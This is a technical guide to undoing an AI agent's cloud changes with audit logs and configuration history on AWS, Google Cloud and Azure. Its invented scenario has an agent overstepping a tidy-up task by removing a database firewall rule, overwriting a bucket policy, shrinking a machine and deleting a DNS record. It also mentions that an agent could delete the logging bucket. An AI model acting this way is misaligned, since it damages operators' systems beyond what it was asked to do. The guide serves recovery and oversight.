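# Using cloud configuration history to reverse changes made by AI agents

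## What an undo needs and what an audit log leaves out

Cloud configuration history is a cloud provider's record of past settings for the servers, networks and access policies in a customer's account. AWS (Amazon Web Services) says customers can use its version for compliance auditing, security analysis, change tracking and troubleshooting. Companies that let AI systems run parts of their infrastructure can also use it to reverse changes those systems should not have made, because the history may hold the settings an operator needs to restore.

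An *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools, here the cloud provider's programming interfaces, which it calls with real credentials. A *resource* is an item that a customer manages in a cloud account, such as a virtual machine, a firewall group or a storage bucket. The provider's interfaces are divided into the *control plane*, which creates, configures and deletes resources, and the *data plane*, which reads and writes what a resource holds, such as the rows of a database or the files in a bucket. Changing who may open a bucket is a control-plane call, while deleting a file inside it is a data-plane call. Configuration history records settings, so it can help restore the bucket's access policy but cannot bring back the file.

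Each provider also keeps an *audit log*, which records who called its interfaces, when, and with what request. The log is called CloudTrail on AWS, Cloud Audit Logs on Google Cloud, and the activity log on Azure. An operator who suspects an agent of breaking something will probably look there first.

### One session, four changes

Take an invented session. An operator tells an agent to tidy a web service, and at 14:00 the agent makes four changes:

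1. It removes the inbound rule for port 5432 from a firewall group that allowed ports 443 and 5432.
2. It overwrites the access policy of a storage bucket.
3. It shrinks a virtual machine.
4. It deletes a DNS record, the entry that connects a domain name to a server's address.

At 15:00 a colleague adds a rule for port 8443 to the same firewall group.

Port 443 carries encrypted web traffic, and 5432 is the usual port for a PostgreSQL database. When someone notices that database connections are failing, the group allows 443 and 8443. The operator wants it to allow 443, 5432 and 8443, a combination it has never had. Restoring its settings from 13:59 would reopen the database port but also undo the colleague's change.

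### Three things an undo needs

To reverse any of these changes, the operator must know which resource changed and have both its *before-state* (its settings immediately before the change) and a call that restores it.

Audit logs usually identify the resource that a call acted on. A CloudTrail entry contains the name of the call, the region, the time and the identity that made the request, and often has a separate field for the resource. The identity comes from the credentials, so if an agent uses an employee's access key, the agent's calls and the employee's calls appear under the same name. The operator then has to separate them by time, network address or client program. Giving the agent its own credentials avoids this problem.

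There is usually a call that restores the old settings. For the bucket policy, it is the same call with the old text. For the firewall rule, it is the call that adds a rule, and for the DNS record, it is the call that creates a record. Making the virtual machine larger again means interrupting it a second time, because AWS requires a machine to be stopped before its type can change.

None of these calls has an option to restore the previous values. The operator must supply them, so the repair depends on finding a record of them.

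### What an entry contains

AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* gives a sample CloudTrail entry for a call that replaces the whole policy of an encryption key. The policy is the list of who may use the key and for which operations. These are the parts of the entry that bear on an undo:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Caller | a user named Alice |
| Time | 1 September 2022, 20:06:16 UTC |
| Call | `PutKeyPolicy` |
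| Resource | one key, with its ID and its full AWS name |
| Request | the complete new policy, a single statement that gives the account every right over the key |
| Response | `null` |

The entry does not include the old policy. If that policy also let an outside auditor's account decrypt files with this key, that permission is now gone, and nothing in the request or response shows that it existed.

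The format AWS defines for a CloudTrail entry has no field reserved for the earlier state of a resource. It has fields for the request parameters, the response elements, additional data that belonged to neither, and identity, time and network details. An AWS service could place old values in the additional data, whose content varies, but the format does not require it. Even the new settings can be missing, because CloudTrail omits the content of the request or response field when that field exceeds 100 KB.

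Entries for deletions can contain even less. AWS publishes sample entries for calls to AWS Config, its configuration history service, and one of them records the deletion of a delivery channel, the setting for where AWS Config sends its records. The request contains only the channel's name, `default`, and the response is `null`. The deletion entry alone isn't enough to rebuild the channel, because it lacks the names of the storage bucket and notification topic, which a sample entry for setting up such a channel includes.

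Two of the agent's four changes fit this pattern on AWS. The call that sets a bucket policy overwrites the existing one, according to a comment in AWS sample code, and the log records only the new policy. Elastic's detection rule *AWS S3 Bucket Policy Added to Allow Public Access* (2025) searches the request parameters of these log entries for a statement that opens the bucket to everyone. The entry is enough to detect a public bucket, but anyone who wants to close the bucket again without cutting off its legitimate users needs another source for the old policy.

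Shrinking the machine leaves a similar record. In AWS's documentation for the resize call, the sample request contains the machine's ID and its new type, `m1.small`, and the response contains a request ID and the value `true`. An operator reading such an entry can see the machine's new size but not its previous one.

All four changes are control-plane calls, which CloudTrail logs by default. For storage buckets, AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* says that the default log includes calls such as `CreateBucket` and `PutBucketPolicy` from the last 90 days, but not requests made to the stored objects. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that customers have to turn on logging for data-plane operations in general and pay extra for it. If the agent had cleaned up by deleting files, the default log might not contain those calls.

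### Entries that do carry earlier values

Some audit logs contain a before-state, and in the invented session those logs would save the operator a good deal of work.

Stopping a machine is the plainest case in which the log records an earlier state. In a sample `StopInstances` entry from AWS, the reply lists two machines, each with a previous state of "running" and a current state of "stopping". The agent's session would include a similar entry, because on AWS the agent would have had to stop the running machine before shrinking it. The log would then show that the machine had been running, but not its original size.

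Removed firewall rules should be easier to restore from the log. AWS's *revoke-security-group-ingress* documents the command that removes inbound rules from a security group, AWS's term for a set of firewall rules. The caller identifies a rule by its ID or by its exact values (protocol, ports and traffic source). A request that uses the values already contains most of the before-state. The command's output also lists the removed rules with their protocol, ports, source and description, which covers requests that used only the ID. CloudTrail has a field for response elements, so these details should be in the log either way.

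AWSInsider's *Recovering From an Accidental Security Group Modification* uses CloudTrail's event history to find the call and work out that it removed access to port 3389, which Windows uses for remote desktop connections. However, in a default network, AWS returns no error when the values in a removal request match no existing rule. The call's presence in the log therefore does not prove that a rule was removed, and AWS recommends checking the group itself.

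A request to delete a DNS record contains the record's before-state, because AWS's *ChangeResourceRecordSets* requires the caller to specify all the values used to create the record. AWS re:Post's *How do I recover deleted DNS records* therefore directs readers to CloudTrail, where the entries contain details such as the record's name, type and time to live (how long other servers may keep a copy of the answer). AWS logs these calls only in its N. Virginia region, so a search in another region will not find them.

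On AWS, the audit log should be enough to restore the firewall rule and the DNS record, but it isn't enough to restore the bucket policy or the machine's size.

Google's log would help with the bucket policy too. Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs* contains a sample entry for `SetIamPolicy`, the call that replaces an access policy. Alongside the request and the response it has a part named `policyDelta`, which lists each change as an action, a role and a member. In the sample the action is "ADD", the role is one for reading private logs, and the member is a single user. Google Cloud's *Class AuditData (1.8.0)* defines this part as the difference between the original policy and the newly set one. With the new policy and the difference in hand, the old policy follows by simple arithmetic:

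old policy = new policy − what the call added + what the call removed

Cloud Storage, Google's service for buckets, is on Google Cloud's list of services that attach this kind of data to their entries.

Google Cloud's `AuditLog` format has a field, `resourceOriginalState`, for the state of a resource before a successful change. In general, it should contain all the changed fields that do not appear elsewhere in the entry. CloudTrail lacks such a field. The definition does not list which services fill the field in, so an operator who wants to rely on it should make a test change to each kind of resource and read the resulting entry.

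Testing is good advice for the policy differences as well, because they can be lost when logs are exported. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 investigation by the security company Permiso, followed one event, the removal of audit logging across all services in a Google Cloud organisation. The entry in Google's own log viewer contained the full difference, but in the copy exported to an outside analysis platform, which had the same ID and timestamp, the difference was empty. A change to a role binding, made through the same method of the same service, was exported intact. Permiso found no documented rule for when the details survive. Many companies keep their long-term logs in such a platform, and their copies may lack the before-state that the original entries contained.

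### A log of calls and a history of states

One could object that the log does contain every before-state, only further back. The old key policy most likely came from an earlier `PutKeyPolicy` call, and that call's entry has the complete old text in its request, so the operator just has to search backwards for it.

This works best for settings that each call replaces as a whole, when the previous call is recent and its request was small enough to log. A machine's size may not have changed since the machine was created, and CloudTrail's standard event history goes back only 90 days unless the customer has arranged to store entries for longer. A firewall group is harder because calls add and remove individual rules. To know what the group allowed at 13:59, the operator has to find every call that tried to change it since its creation, discard the ones that failed, sort the rest by time because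 AWS delivers log files in no particular order, and then apply them. Settings that the provider filled in by default may never appear in any request. The task is like working out a bank balance from a list of deposits and withdrawals, where one missing line makes the result wrong and nothing on the list shows that it is missing.

A configuration history describes a resource at successive times, so the operator can read the last description from before the agent's call. AWS describes CloudTrail as the tool for finding out who made a call to modify a resource, and AWS Config as the tool for finding out what the resource looked like. An undo needs both kinds of record. The operator uses the audit log to list the resources the agent touched from 14:00 on, and the configuration history to look up the settings each one had before the agent changed it.

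Three services keep such histories, each in its own form:

- AWS Config stores a record of a resource's settings at a point in time.
- Google Cloud Asset Inventory keeps past settings of resources and of the policies attached to them, and Google's word for both is assets.
- Azure resource change history stores the properties that changed, with their old and new values. j_folberth (2022), in *Tracking Azure History with Azure Resource Graph*, described it as a preview feature that went back 14 days.

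A history of states helps with an undo only if recording started before the damage. AWS customers must turn on AWS Config separately in each region, and AWSInsider advises readers who hadn't enabled it before their accident to use CloudTrail instead. If an operator first turns on AWS Config after a machine has been shrunk, its history won't include the machine's original size.

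## How AWS Config records past settings

When a customer turns on AWS Config, the service finds the resources of supported types in that region and writes a *configuration item* for each one, which is a record of that resource's settings at that time. AWS says the service then writes a new item whenever a resource's settings change. If an agent edits a firewall group that nobody has edited since recording began, the group's first item contains the settings from before the agent's edit.

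A component called the *configuration recorder* stores these items. By default, it records every supported resource type in its region. A customer can limit it to chosen types, but then the other types have no history to restore from.

### From a removed rule to a stored record

AWS explains the process with an example close to the first change in the invented session. Someone removes an egress rule, which allows outgoing traffic, from a security group. AWS Config then takes these steps:

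1. It detects the change and calls Describe for the group. Describe and List are the ordinary read-only calls that return a resource's current settings.
2. It calls Describe for every virtual machine associated with the group.
3. It writes a configuration item for the group and one for each machine.
4. It delivers the items to a storage bucket that the customer has chosen.

AWS Config reads settings from the control plane rather than from the request that changed them, so a configuration item can include values that the provider filled in by default and values that someone set years ago and hasn't changed since. An operator with this item doesn't need to reconstruct a firewall group's rules from past calls in the audit log.

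AWS Config reads a resource's settings after the change, so the new configuration item contains the new state. The previous state is in the item that AWS Config had already written.

AWS Config also records items for the machines because it tracks relationships between resources. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that describing a machine returns its security groups, which gives a direct relationship from the machine to the group. A change to the group therefore also produces an item for the machine. Describing a group returns nothing about machines, but for some older resource types AWS Config also works out this reverse, "indirect" relationship, so a change to a machine can produce an item for its security group.

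AWS's descriptions differ on how often this happens, so operators should be ready for either behavior. The FAQ says that any change to a group produces an item for the machine, while another AWS page says that AWS Config records related resources only "if these resources actually changed". In the invented session, the agent also stopped and shrank a virtual machine. If that machine uses the firewall group, the group's history may contain several items from shortly after 14:00 with identical rules, so the second-newest item may not show the group's state before the agent's changes. Customers can ask AWS Support to disable indirect relationships, which should remove most of the extra items.

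AWS Config also checks resources periodically and writes items for those whose settings have changed, which catches changes that weren't made through a call to AWS's interfaces. The FAQ gives a wait of up to 12 hours for what it calls automatic baselining, but this applies only to the default resources that AWS creates with a new virtual network, and only when indirect relationships are off. An agent makes its changes through the interfaces, so AWS Config should normally record them without waiting for the periodic check.

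### What a configuration item contains

AWS's *ConfigurationItem* defines the fields of an item. Several of them only identify the resource: its account, region, type, ID and creation time. These are the ones that bear on an undo:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `configuration` | the settings from the Describe or List call |
| `supplementaryConfiguration` | further settings, for certain resource types |
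| `relationships` | related resources, with the nature of each link |
| `tags` | the customer's own labels, as names and values |
| `configurationItemCaptureTime` | when AWS Config captured the item |
| `configurationStateId` | an identifier that puts a resource's items in order |
| `configurationItemMD5Hash` | a short code computed from the resource's state, for comparing items |
| `configurationItemStatus` | whether the resource is new, updated, deleted or outside the recorder's scope |

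The `configuration` field holds most of what an operator wants. AWS's *Example Configuration Item Change Notifications* includes an item for a virtual machine whose settings list its type as `t2.micro`. The log entry for the agent's resize call, the third change in the session, doesn't include the old type. An item like this one, captured before the resize, would supply it.

The settings are in JSON, a text format for nested names and values. The history query returns them in the `configuration` field as a single string, which a program has to decode before it can read any of them. The values in `supplementaryConfiguration` also have to be decoded. An operator searching for an old policy should look in both fields, and a backup script that copies only `configuration` could lose some of the settings from before the change.

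The `relationships` field helps show what a repair will affect. AWS's sample response for a security group lists four machines, each marked "Is associated with Instance". AWS's *Components of a Configuration Item* warns that relationships don't include network or data flows, so the item for the session's firewall group could list the machines that use it, but not which programs had been connecting to the database through port 5432.

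An empty `tags` field is weak evidence that a resource had no tags. AWS Config doesn't capture tags if the resource type doesn't support them or if the Describe response leaves them out. In the second case, the resource may have had tags that no configuration item contains.

The capture time is usually a little later than the change. In AWS's example, a disk was attached to a machine at 23:46:28, and the capture time is about 41 seconds later. The item that shows the agent's 14:00 change will probably have a capture time shortly after 14:00, but the delay can be longer.

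AWS promises only that the state identifier gives the order of a resource's items. In its 2017 samples, the identifier is the capture time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, but an older sample has `1`, so a program shouldn't depend on it being a timestamp.

*Components of a Configuration Item* says that the hash field has been empty since version 1.3 of the format, although *ConfigurationItem* still recommends using it to compare the states of two items. A script that compared two empty hashes would find them equal and report that nothing had changed, so it is safer to compare the settings themselves.

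The status has five possible values:

- `OK` means that AWS Config recorded an update.
- `ResourceDiscovered` means that the resource was new to AWS Config. The resource itself may be years old, because every existing resource is new to the service when recording starts.
- `ResourceDeleted` marks a deletion.
- `ResourceNotRecorded` and `ResourceDeletedNotRecorded` mean that AWS Config noticed the resource or its deletion but did not record the settings, because the recorder doesn't cover that type.

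Another field, `relatedEvents`, once listed the CloudTrail entries behind a change. It too has been empty since version 1.3, so the operator must find another way to match an item to the agent's call.

Each configuration item contains all the settings that AWS Config reads for the resource, including the ones that did not change. An operator can therefore read the earlier settings from the last item recorded before the agent's call, without piecing them together from a series of smaller changes.

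### Where the records go

AWS Config sends its records to the storage bucket and the notification topic named in its delivery channel. The topic belongs to AWS's Simple Notification Service (SNS) and passes each message on to subscribers such as email addresses or programs. The records leave in three forms:

| Form | Content | Timing | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration history file | items for the resources of one type that changed | every six hours, if there were changes | bucket |
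| Configuration snapshot | items for all recorded resources | on request or on a schedule | bucket |
| Configuration stream | one message for each new item | within minutes of a change | SNS topic |

A history file covers one period and lists only the resources that changed during it. AWS's sample file for disk volumes contains three items, two for a disk that changed twice and one for a disk that changed once. The file that covers 14:00 should contain the new settings of the session's firewall group, but the group's previous settings are in the file from whenever it last changed before that, which could be months earlier. AWS Config doesn't alter the bucket's rules for deleting old files, so whether that earlier file still exists depends on the customer.

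A snapshot includes the group however long ago it last changed. Snapshots are therefore convenient when an agent has changed many resources, provided they were taken before the session. A snapshot requested at 16:00 would record the damage. A sample delivery channel from AWS schedules a snapshot every twelve hours. On that schedule, the latest one could be missing half a day of legitimate changes.

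The stream can be the quickest source, because each message contains both the new item and a list of its differences from the previous one. This list, `configurationItemDiff`, gives the previous value, the updated value and the type of change for every property that changed. AWS's *How do I understand the configurationItemDiff field in Amazon SNS ConfigurationItemChangeNotification notifications?* includes an example in which an access policy is removed from a user. The previous value is the policy's name and complete text, and the updated value is `null`, so an operator could restore the policy from the message alone.

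The differences need careful reading, though. In another AWS example, someone moves a machine from one security group to another. The list shows the machine's network interface as deleted and then created, even though the interface has kept the same ID and only its group has changed. An operator who saw "DELETE" might create a new network interface unnecessarily.

Messages are useful later only if something received and kept them. AWS recommends subscribing a queue and having a program process the messages from there. AWS's *Example Compliance Change Notification* also includes the same kind of message in the format of EventBridge, AWS's service for routing events to other programs, so a customer can collect the differences that way too.

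#### Oversized notifications

An SNS message can contain at most 256 KB of text. When a change notification is larger, AWS Config sends a summary through the topic and puts the complete notification in the bucket. The sample summary in AWS's *Example Oversized Configuration Item Change Notification* gives the resource's ID, the type of change, the capture time and the location of the full file, but not the settings or their previous values. A program that archives only SNS messages will therefore lack those details for the largest resources.

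Delivery to the bucket can also fail. In AWS's sample failure, the location is empty and the error is `NoSuchBucket`. An agent could cause this error by deleting the delivery bucket during a clean-up.

AWS provides code for handling an oversized notification. It takes the resource's type and ID from the summary, calls `GetResourceConfigHistory` (the query for past items) and uses the first item in the response. The code sets no time range and the query returns the newest item first, so it retrieves the resource's latest recorded settings. That is reasonable for a program that needs the new state, but an operator who reused the code to undo an agent's change would retrieve the agent's settings, or those from a later change.

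### Querying the history

For a single resource, an operator can open its timeline in the AWS console and step back through the items. A program uses `GetResourceConfigHistory`. AWS's *GetResourceConfigHistory* lists these parameters:

| Parameter | Purpose | If omitted |
|---|---|---|
| `resourceType` and `resourceId` | choose the resource | the call is invalid |
| `earlierTime` | sets the start of the period | the period starts at the first recorded item |
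| `laterTime` | sets the end of the period | the period ends now |
| `chronologicalOrder` | `Reverse` for newest first, `Forward` for oldest first | `Reverse` |
| `limit` | sets the number of items per page, up to 100 | 10 |
| `nextToken` | continues from the previous page | the response starts at the first page |

The query covers one resource at a time, so the operator first needs to get the list of affected resources from the audit log. If an agent changed 200 resources, the operator has to make at least 200 calls.

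Each call can span no more than seven days. AWS says that a page will therefore often contain fewer items than the limit, and that the caller can use the token to continue. An undo may need many calls, because the before-state of a rarely edited resource is old. If a firewall group last changed 90 days before the agent's session, searching backwards seven days at a time takes 13 calls to reach that item. A script that stops at the first short or empty page could wrongly report that no before-state exists. It should continue until it finds an item or the response no longer contains a token.

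### The two records for the firewall change

In the session, the agent removed the security group's inbound rule for port 5432 at 14:00, and a colleague added a rule for port 8443 at 15:00. Suppose AWS Config was recording every change to the group, which had last changed 16 days earlier. Suppose also that, before the agent's change, port 443 was open to everyone and port 5432 was open only to the company's internal network, 10.0.0.0/16.

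The operator gets the group's ID and the exact time of the removal call from CloudTrail, then runs two searches. The first sets `laterTime` to the time of the call and keeps the default order, so the first item it returns is the last one from before the change. It should take three calls to get back 16 days. The second search sets `earlierTime` to the time of the call and the order to `Forward`, so it starts with the first item from after the change. If that item still shows the old rules, for example because a change to a machine produced it, the operator moves on to the next one.

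In the first item, the part of `configuration` that lists inbound rules would look like this, in the format of AWS's samples:

```json
"ipPermissions": [
  {"ipProtocol": "tcp", "fromPort": 443, "toPort": 443,
   "userIdGroupPairs": [], "ipRanges": ["0.0.0.0/0"]},
  {"ipProtocol": "tcp", "fromPort": 5432, "toPort": 5432,
   "userIdGroupPairs": [], "ipRanges": ["10.0.0.0/16"]}
]
```

In the second item, captured shortly after 14:00, one entry remains:

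```json
"ipPermissions": [
  {"ipProtocol": "tcp", "fromPort": 443, "toPort": 443,
   "userIdGroupPairs": [], "ipRanges": ["0.0.0.0/0"]}
]
```

The range `0.0.0.0/0` means any address, and `userIdGroupPairs` would list other security groups allowed to connect. The difference between the two items is the whole entry for port 5432, which contains the protocol, port and permitted source that the operator needs for the call that adds a rule. Comparing the lists rule by rule is best, because a plain text comparison would also report a difference if the same rules came back in another order.

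The colleague's change produced a third item, in which the group allows ports 443 and 8443. The searches need time limits because an operator who asked for the group's history at 16:00 and compared the two newest items would probably find only that someone had added port 8443. The agent's removal of port 5432 would appear one comparison earlier, or several earlier if changes to machines had produced extra items in between.

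The two configuration items prove that the security group changed, because the rule is present in one and missing from the next. CloudTrail should also contain the removed rule, but a logged removal request doesn't prove that the group changed.

The log may still be a better source for a rule's description. The command that removes a rule returns its description, if it had one, but the rules in AWS's sample items, which date from 2014 and 2017, have none. Newer items may include descriptions, and an operator can check by looking at a current item for one of their own groups. A rule restored without its description would still let the same traffic through, but the next person to review the group wouldn't have the note explaining why the port was open.

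## How Google Cloud Asset Inventory records past settings

Google Cloud Asset Inventory stores a resource's past settings as a series of full copies, each with a start and an end time. To undo an agent's change, an operator looks for the before-state, which is the copy that was valid until the change took effect.

Google describes the inventory as a global service, whereas AWS customers have to turn on AWS Config in each region. Customers may not need to turn on Google's recording. Cloudaware, which sells cloud management software, says the inventory runs even if a customer hasn't enabled its API, and that the API is needed only to search and export the data. Google's instructions begin with enabling the API, so a cautious customer would do that before giving an agent credentials.

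### Copies and their windows

An asset's history is a list of records in a format called `TemporalAsset`. Google Cloud's *Method: batchGetAssetsHistory* defines its fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `window` | the start and end of the period in which Google observed this copy |
| `asset` | the copy itself |
| `deleted` | whether the asset no longer exists |
| `priorAsset` | the copy before this one, set only in real-time feeds |
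| `priorAssetState` | whether `priorAsset` is usable |

A sample response in Google Cloud's *Get asset histories* contains two records for one virtual machine. The earlier record covers 30 January 2024 to 16:00:28 UTC on 3 February, and the later one starts at the same microsecond and ends on 5 February. If an agent had made the change on 3 February, the earlier record would contain the machine's settings from before the change.

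Each copy also has an `updateTime`, but comparing windows is a safer way to find the state before a change. The `updateTime` equals the end of the copy's window in the history sample but the start in Google's sample feed message. If it equals the end, the copy from before a 14:00 change would have an `updateTime` of 14:00, and a script that searched for the last copy updated before 14:00 would skip it.

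### Content types

What a copy contains depends on the *content type* in the query:

| Content type | What the copy adds |
|---|---|
| none | nothing beyond the asset's name, last update time and place in the organisation |
| `RESOURCE` | the resource's settings |
| `IAM_POLICY` | the resource's access policy |
| `ORG_POLICY` | organisation policies, which restrict the settings that people may choose |
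| `ACCESS_POLICY` | the policy from Access Context Manager, a service that can limit access by network or device |
| `RELATIONSHIP` | related assets, such as the disk that a machine uses |
| `OS_INVENTORY` | information about the operating system on a virtual machine |

The content type is optional, but if an operator leaves it out, the history contains no settings. The operator could then wrongly conclude that Google never recorded them, when repeating the query with a content type would return them.

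The names are also easy to confuse. To recover a bucket's access policy, the operator needs `IAM_POLICY` (IAM stands for Identity and Access Management), not `ACCESS_POLICY`. `ORG_POLICY` returns only policies in Google's older format. For the newer format, Google Cloud directs customers to use `RESOURCE` with the resource type `orgpolicy.googleapis.com/Policy`.

AWS Config includes relationships in its configuration items, but Google's `RELATIONSHIP` type requires a paid tier of Security Command Center or access to Gemini Cloud Assist. Google may also work out a relationship at a different time from the asset's update, so their timestamps can differ.

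Each query takes one content type. In the invented session, finding the old access policy requires a query with `IAM_POLICY`, while finding the old firewall rule, machine size and DNS record requires `RESOURCE`. Google's sample `RESOURCE` copy of a virtual machine includes its machine type (`n2d-standard-2`), disks and network interfaces. Google regularly adds resource types, and its *Cloud Asset Inventory release notes* list DNS record sets as added in May 2025.

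### Querying the history

Asset history is available through `batchGetAssetsHistory` in the API and `gcloud asset get-history` in Google's command-line tool. Both accept up to 100 asset names per call. If an agent changed 200 resources in one project, an investigator can retrieve the same content type for all of them in two calls, compared with at least 200 calls to AWS Config.

Google groups resources into projects, which can sit in folders within an organisation. The query covers a project or an organisation but not a folder. An operator whose agent worked across a folder can query the whole organisation or each project in the folder.

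The response includes every copy whose window overlaps the requested period. A query for the half hour on either side of the agent's call should therefore return the before-state even if those settings had been in place for weeks. With AWS Config, the operator might have to search backwards seven days at a time to find the before-state. Google Cloud's *Review IAM allow policy history* also gives a seven-day limit for each query, though *Get asset histories* doesn't mention one. An operator who knows when the change happened needs a much shorter period. The period must fall within the last 35 days.

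The API treats missing times in a way that can help or mislead:

- If the caller gives only an end time, the API returns the copy that was valid at that time. An end time just before the agent's first call should return the before-state alone.
- If the caller gives neither time, the end time defaults to the present, so the API returns only the current settings.

Google's Python and Java samples omit both the start time and the end time, so an operator who reuses them to undo a change has to add at least an end time.

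The call returns an error if an asset in the list doesn't exist, so one misspelt name may cost the operator the whole batch.

### The old policy of the bucket

Suppose the session took place on Google Cloud on 5 October 2026, with times in UTC, and that the agent overwrote the access policy of a bucket called `shop-images`. Nobody had changed the policy for 16 days. The operator finds the time of the change in the audit log, where Cloud Storage lists it under the method name `storage.setIamPermissions`, and asks for the hour around it:

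```
gcloud asset get-history \
    --project=shop-prod \
    --asset-names=//storage.googleapis.com/shop-images \
    --content-type=iam-policy \
    --start-time="2026-10-05T13:30:00Z" \
    --end-time="2026-10-05T14:30:00Z"
```

The response would contain two copies. Shortened to the parts that matter here, it would look like this:

```yaml
---
asset:
  iamPolicy:
    bindings:
    - members:
      - serviceAccount:web@shop-prod.iam.gserviceaccount.com
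      role: roles/storage.objectViewer
window:
  startTime: '2026-10-05T14:00:04Z'
---
asset:
  iamPolicy:
    bindings:
    - members:
      - serviceAccount:web@shop-prod.iam.gserviceaccount.com
      role: roles/storage.objectViewer
    - members:
      - group:editors@example.com
      role: roles/storage.objectAdmin
window:
  startTime: '2026-09-19T09:12:40Z'
  endTime: '2026-10-05T14:00:04Z'
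```

A *binding* pairs a role with the members who hold it. The older copy has two bindings, one that lets the web service read the bucket's files and one that lets a group of editors manage them. The agent's policy contains only the web service's binding, so the editors have lost their access. The older copy's window ends exactly when the agent's begins, so it is the before-state. The operator now has the complete old policy and doesn't need to find the call that set it in September.

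The audit log offers a check, because the `policyDelta` part of the entry should list the editors' binding as removed.

If the agent had overwritten the policy twice, the response would contain three copies, and the second-newest would be the result of the agent's first overwrite. So the operator should look for the copy that was valid until the agent's first call.

The operator should copy each binding in full, including any condition. The sample policy in Google Cloud's *Restore a previous version of an IAM allow policy* includes a binding with a condition that ends one user's access on 1 October 2020. Copying only the roles and members would make that access permanent.

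A resource has at most one access policy of its own, according to Google Cloud's *google.cloud.asset v1.types.Asset*, but people can also get access to a bucket through the policy of the project that contains it. The project is a separate asset with its own history, under a name such as `//cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/projects/shop-prod`. If the editors had held their access through the project's policy, the bucket's history wouldn't show how they lost it.

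### Gaps in access-policy history

For the `IAM_POLICY` content type, the history query returns copies only for times when the asset and its policy both existed, which Google warns can create gaps. For the other content types, the query also returns records of deleted assets.

Suppose someone removed a bucket's policy on Friday, and an agent set a new one at 14:00 on Monday. The history would contain a copy that ends on Friday, a copy that starts at 14:00 on Monday, and nothing in between. The bucket had no policy just before the agent's change, so a script that restored the last copy from before that change would bring back the access removed on Friday. The script should first check that the older copy's window ends when the agent's copy starts.

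A query for Monday afternoon alone would return only the agent's policy. The operator can run the query again with `RESOURCE` to see whether the bucket existed before 14:00. If it did, it probably had no policy. But Google promises only best-effort consistency for historical data, so the inventory could have missed a policy that someone set over the weekend. The operator can also check the audit log. If the `policyDelta` lists removed members, the bucket already had a policy before that change.

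An agent can also create a gap by removing a policy or deleting the bucket. The history should still contain the old policy in a copy whose window ends at 14:00, but no copy follows it. A script that requires copies from both before and after the change would fail in these cases.

### Exporting everything at a chosen time

The history query needs asset names, and after a long session the operator may not have a complete list. The operator can instead export the metadata of every supported asset in a project, folder or organisation, as it stood at a chosen time in the last 35 days. An export requested at 16:00 can show the state at 13:59, whereas a snapshot that AWS Config takes at 16:00 includes the damage.

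The operator can then export the current state and compare the two exports. The differences include everything that changed in between, such as the colleague's work, so the operator still needs the audit log to tell which changes the agent made.

Google Cloud's *Export asset metadata to Cloud Storage* describes exports to a file in a bucket, with one JSON asset per line. Google Cloud's *Export asset metadata to BigQuery* describes exports to a table in Google's data warehouse, which suits comparing thousands of assets because the operator can use a database query. According to Google Cloud's *Method: exportAssets*, an export usually finishes within five minutes for an organisation or project of ordinary size.

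Exports also take a content type, and without one they contain only basic information about each asset. The operator needs two exports to recover both settings and access policies.

The destination bucket can't have a retention policy, which would prevent anyone from deleting files before a set time. A company that keeps regular exports as a safeguard should therefore copy them to a place where the agent's credentials don't work.

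### Feeds and the prior copy

A *feed* sends a message through Pub/Sub, Google's messaging service, whenever a chosen asset changes. The message contains the asset's metadata from before the change. Google Cloud's *Monitor asset changes with Pub/Sub* includes a sample message about a bucket, with its latest metadata in `asset` and its previous metadata in `priorAsset`.

An operator could therefore see the settings from before and after the agent's change in a stored message, without querying the history, for as long as the company kept the message. With AWS Config's messages, the operator has to reconstruct the full earlier settings from the list of differences.

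Before using `priorAsset`, a program should check `priorAssetState`:

- `PRESENT` means that the prior copy is there.
- `DOES_NOT_EXIST` means that the current copy is the first one Google knows of.
- `DELETED` means that the prior record is a deletion.
- `INVALID` means that Google failed to fill in the prior copy, so the operator has to fall back on the history query.

A feed has to exist before the agent starts work, and a new one can take up to ten minutes to become active. Capturing changes to the bucket policy in the session would require a feed with the content type `IAM_POLICY`, while Google's sample message uses `RESOURCE`. A test change to a bucket's policy would show whether the old bindings arrive in `priorAsset`.

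Customers can add conditions to limit the messages. One of Google's example conditions sends a message only when a firewall's list of allowed traffic is longer than in the prior copy, so it would miss an agent that removed an entry. If Google encounters an error while evaluating a condition, it logs the error and doesn't send the message. A feed used to archive before-states is therefore safer without conditions.

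A program can reverse changes as soon as the messages arrive. When Google launched feeds in beta, *Cloud Asset Inventory product updates* (Yang, 2019) gave the example of a function that reverts a change to an access policy. But the `TemporalAsset` format has no field for the caller, so the function would also have to check the audit log to avoid reversing a colleague's legitimate change along with the agent's.

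## How Azure records changes to resources

Azure's queryable history contains the differences between versions of a resource, while AWS Config and Google Cloud Asset Inventory store copies of its settings that an operator compares to see what an agent changed. When someone creates, updates or deletes a resource, Azure writes a *change record*. For an update, the record lists only the properties that changed, each with its old and new value, so an operator can read a changed property's old value without comparing copies.

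Operators search these records through Azure Resource Graph, Azure's query service for resources. Microsoft provides the history for all subscriptions (the accounts that hold customers' Azure resources) with no setup or extra charge. An operator who learns about the history only after an agent has broken something can still use it if the change is less than 14 days old.

### What a change record contains

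Azure stores each change record as a resource of the type `Microsoft.Resources/changes`, attached to the resource that changed. Microsoft (2023) lists this type as read-only, so customers can refer to a record in a deployment template but can't deploy one. To restore a setting, the operator has to copy the old value into an ordinary update of the resource.

These are the fields that bear on an undo:

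| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `targetResourceId` | the resource that changed |
| `changeType` | `Create`, `Update` or `Delete` |
| `changes` | the changed properties, each under its path |
| `previousValue` and `newValue` | a property's value before and after the change |
| `isTruncated` | a marker for a shortened value |
| `previousResourceSnapshotId` and `newResourceSnapshotId` | identifiers for snapshots of the whole resource before and after the change |
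| `changesCount` | the number of changed properties |
| `timestamp` | the time of the change |

Other fields, such as `changedBy`, help identify who made the change.

A property's path is its place in the resource's settings. For example, `properties.hardwareProfile.vmSize` is the path to the size of a virtual machine, and `tags.key1` is the path to the value of a tag named `key1`.

In Microsoft's sample record of an update to a virtual machine, one of the two changed properties is a tag whose previous value is `"null"` and whose new value is `"NewTagValue"`. The tag didn't exist before, so reversing the change means removing it. A script that copied the previous value would give the machine a tag containing the word "null". Microsoft's *Changes* defines previous and new values as strings, so a script may also have to convert text back into numbers or true-or-false settings.

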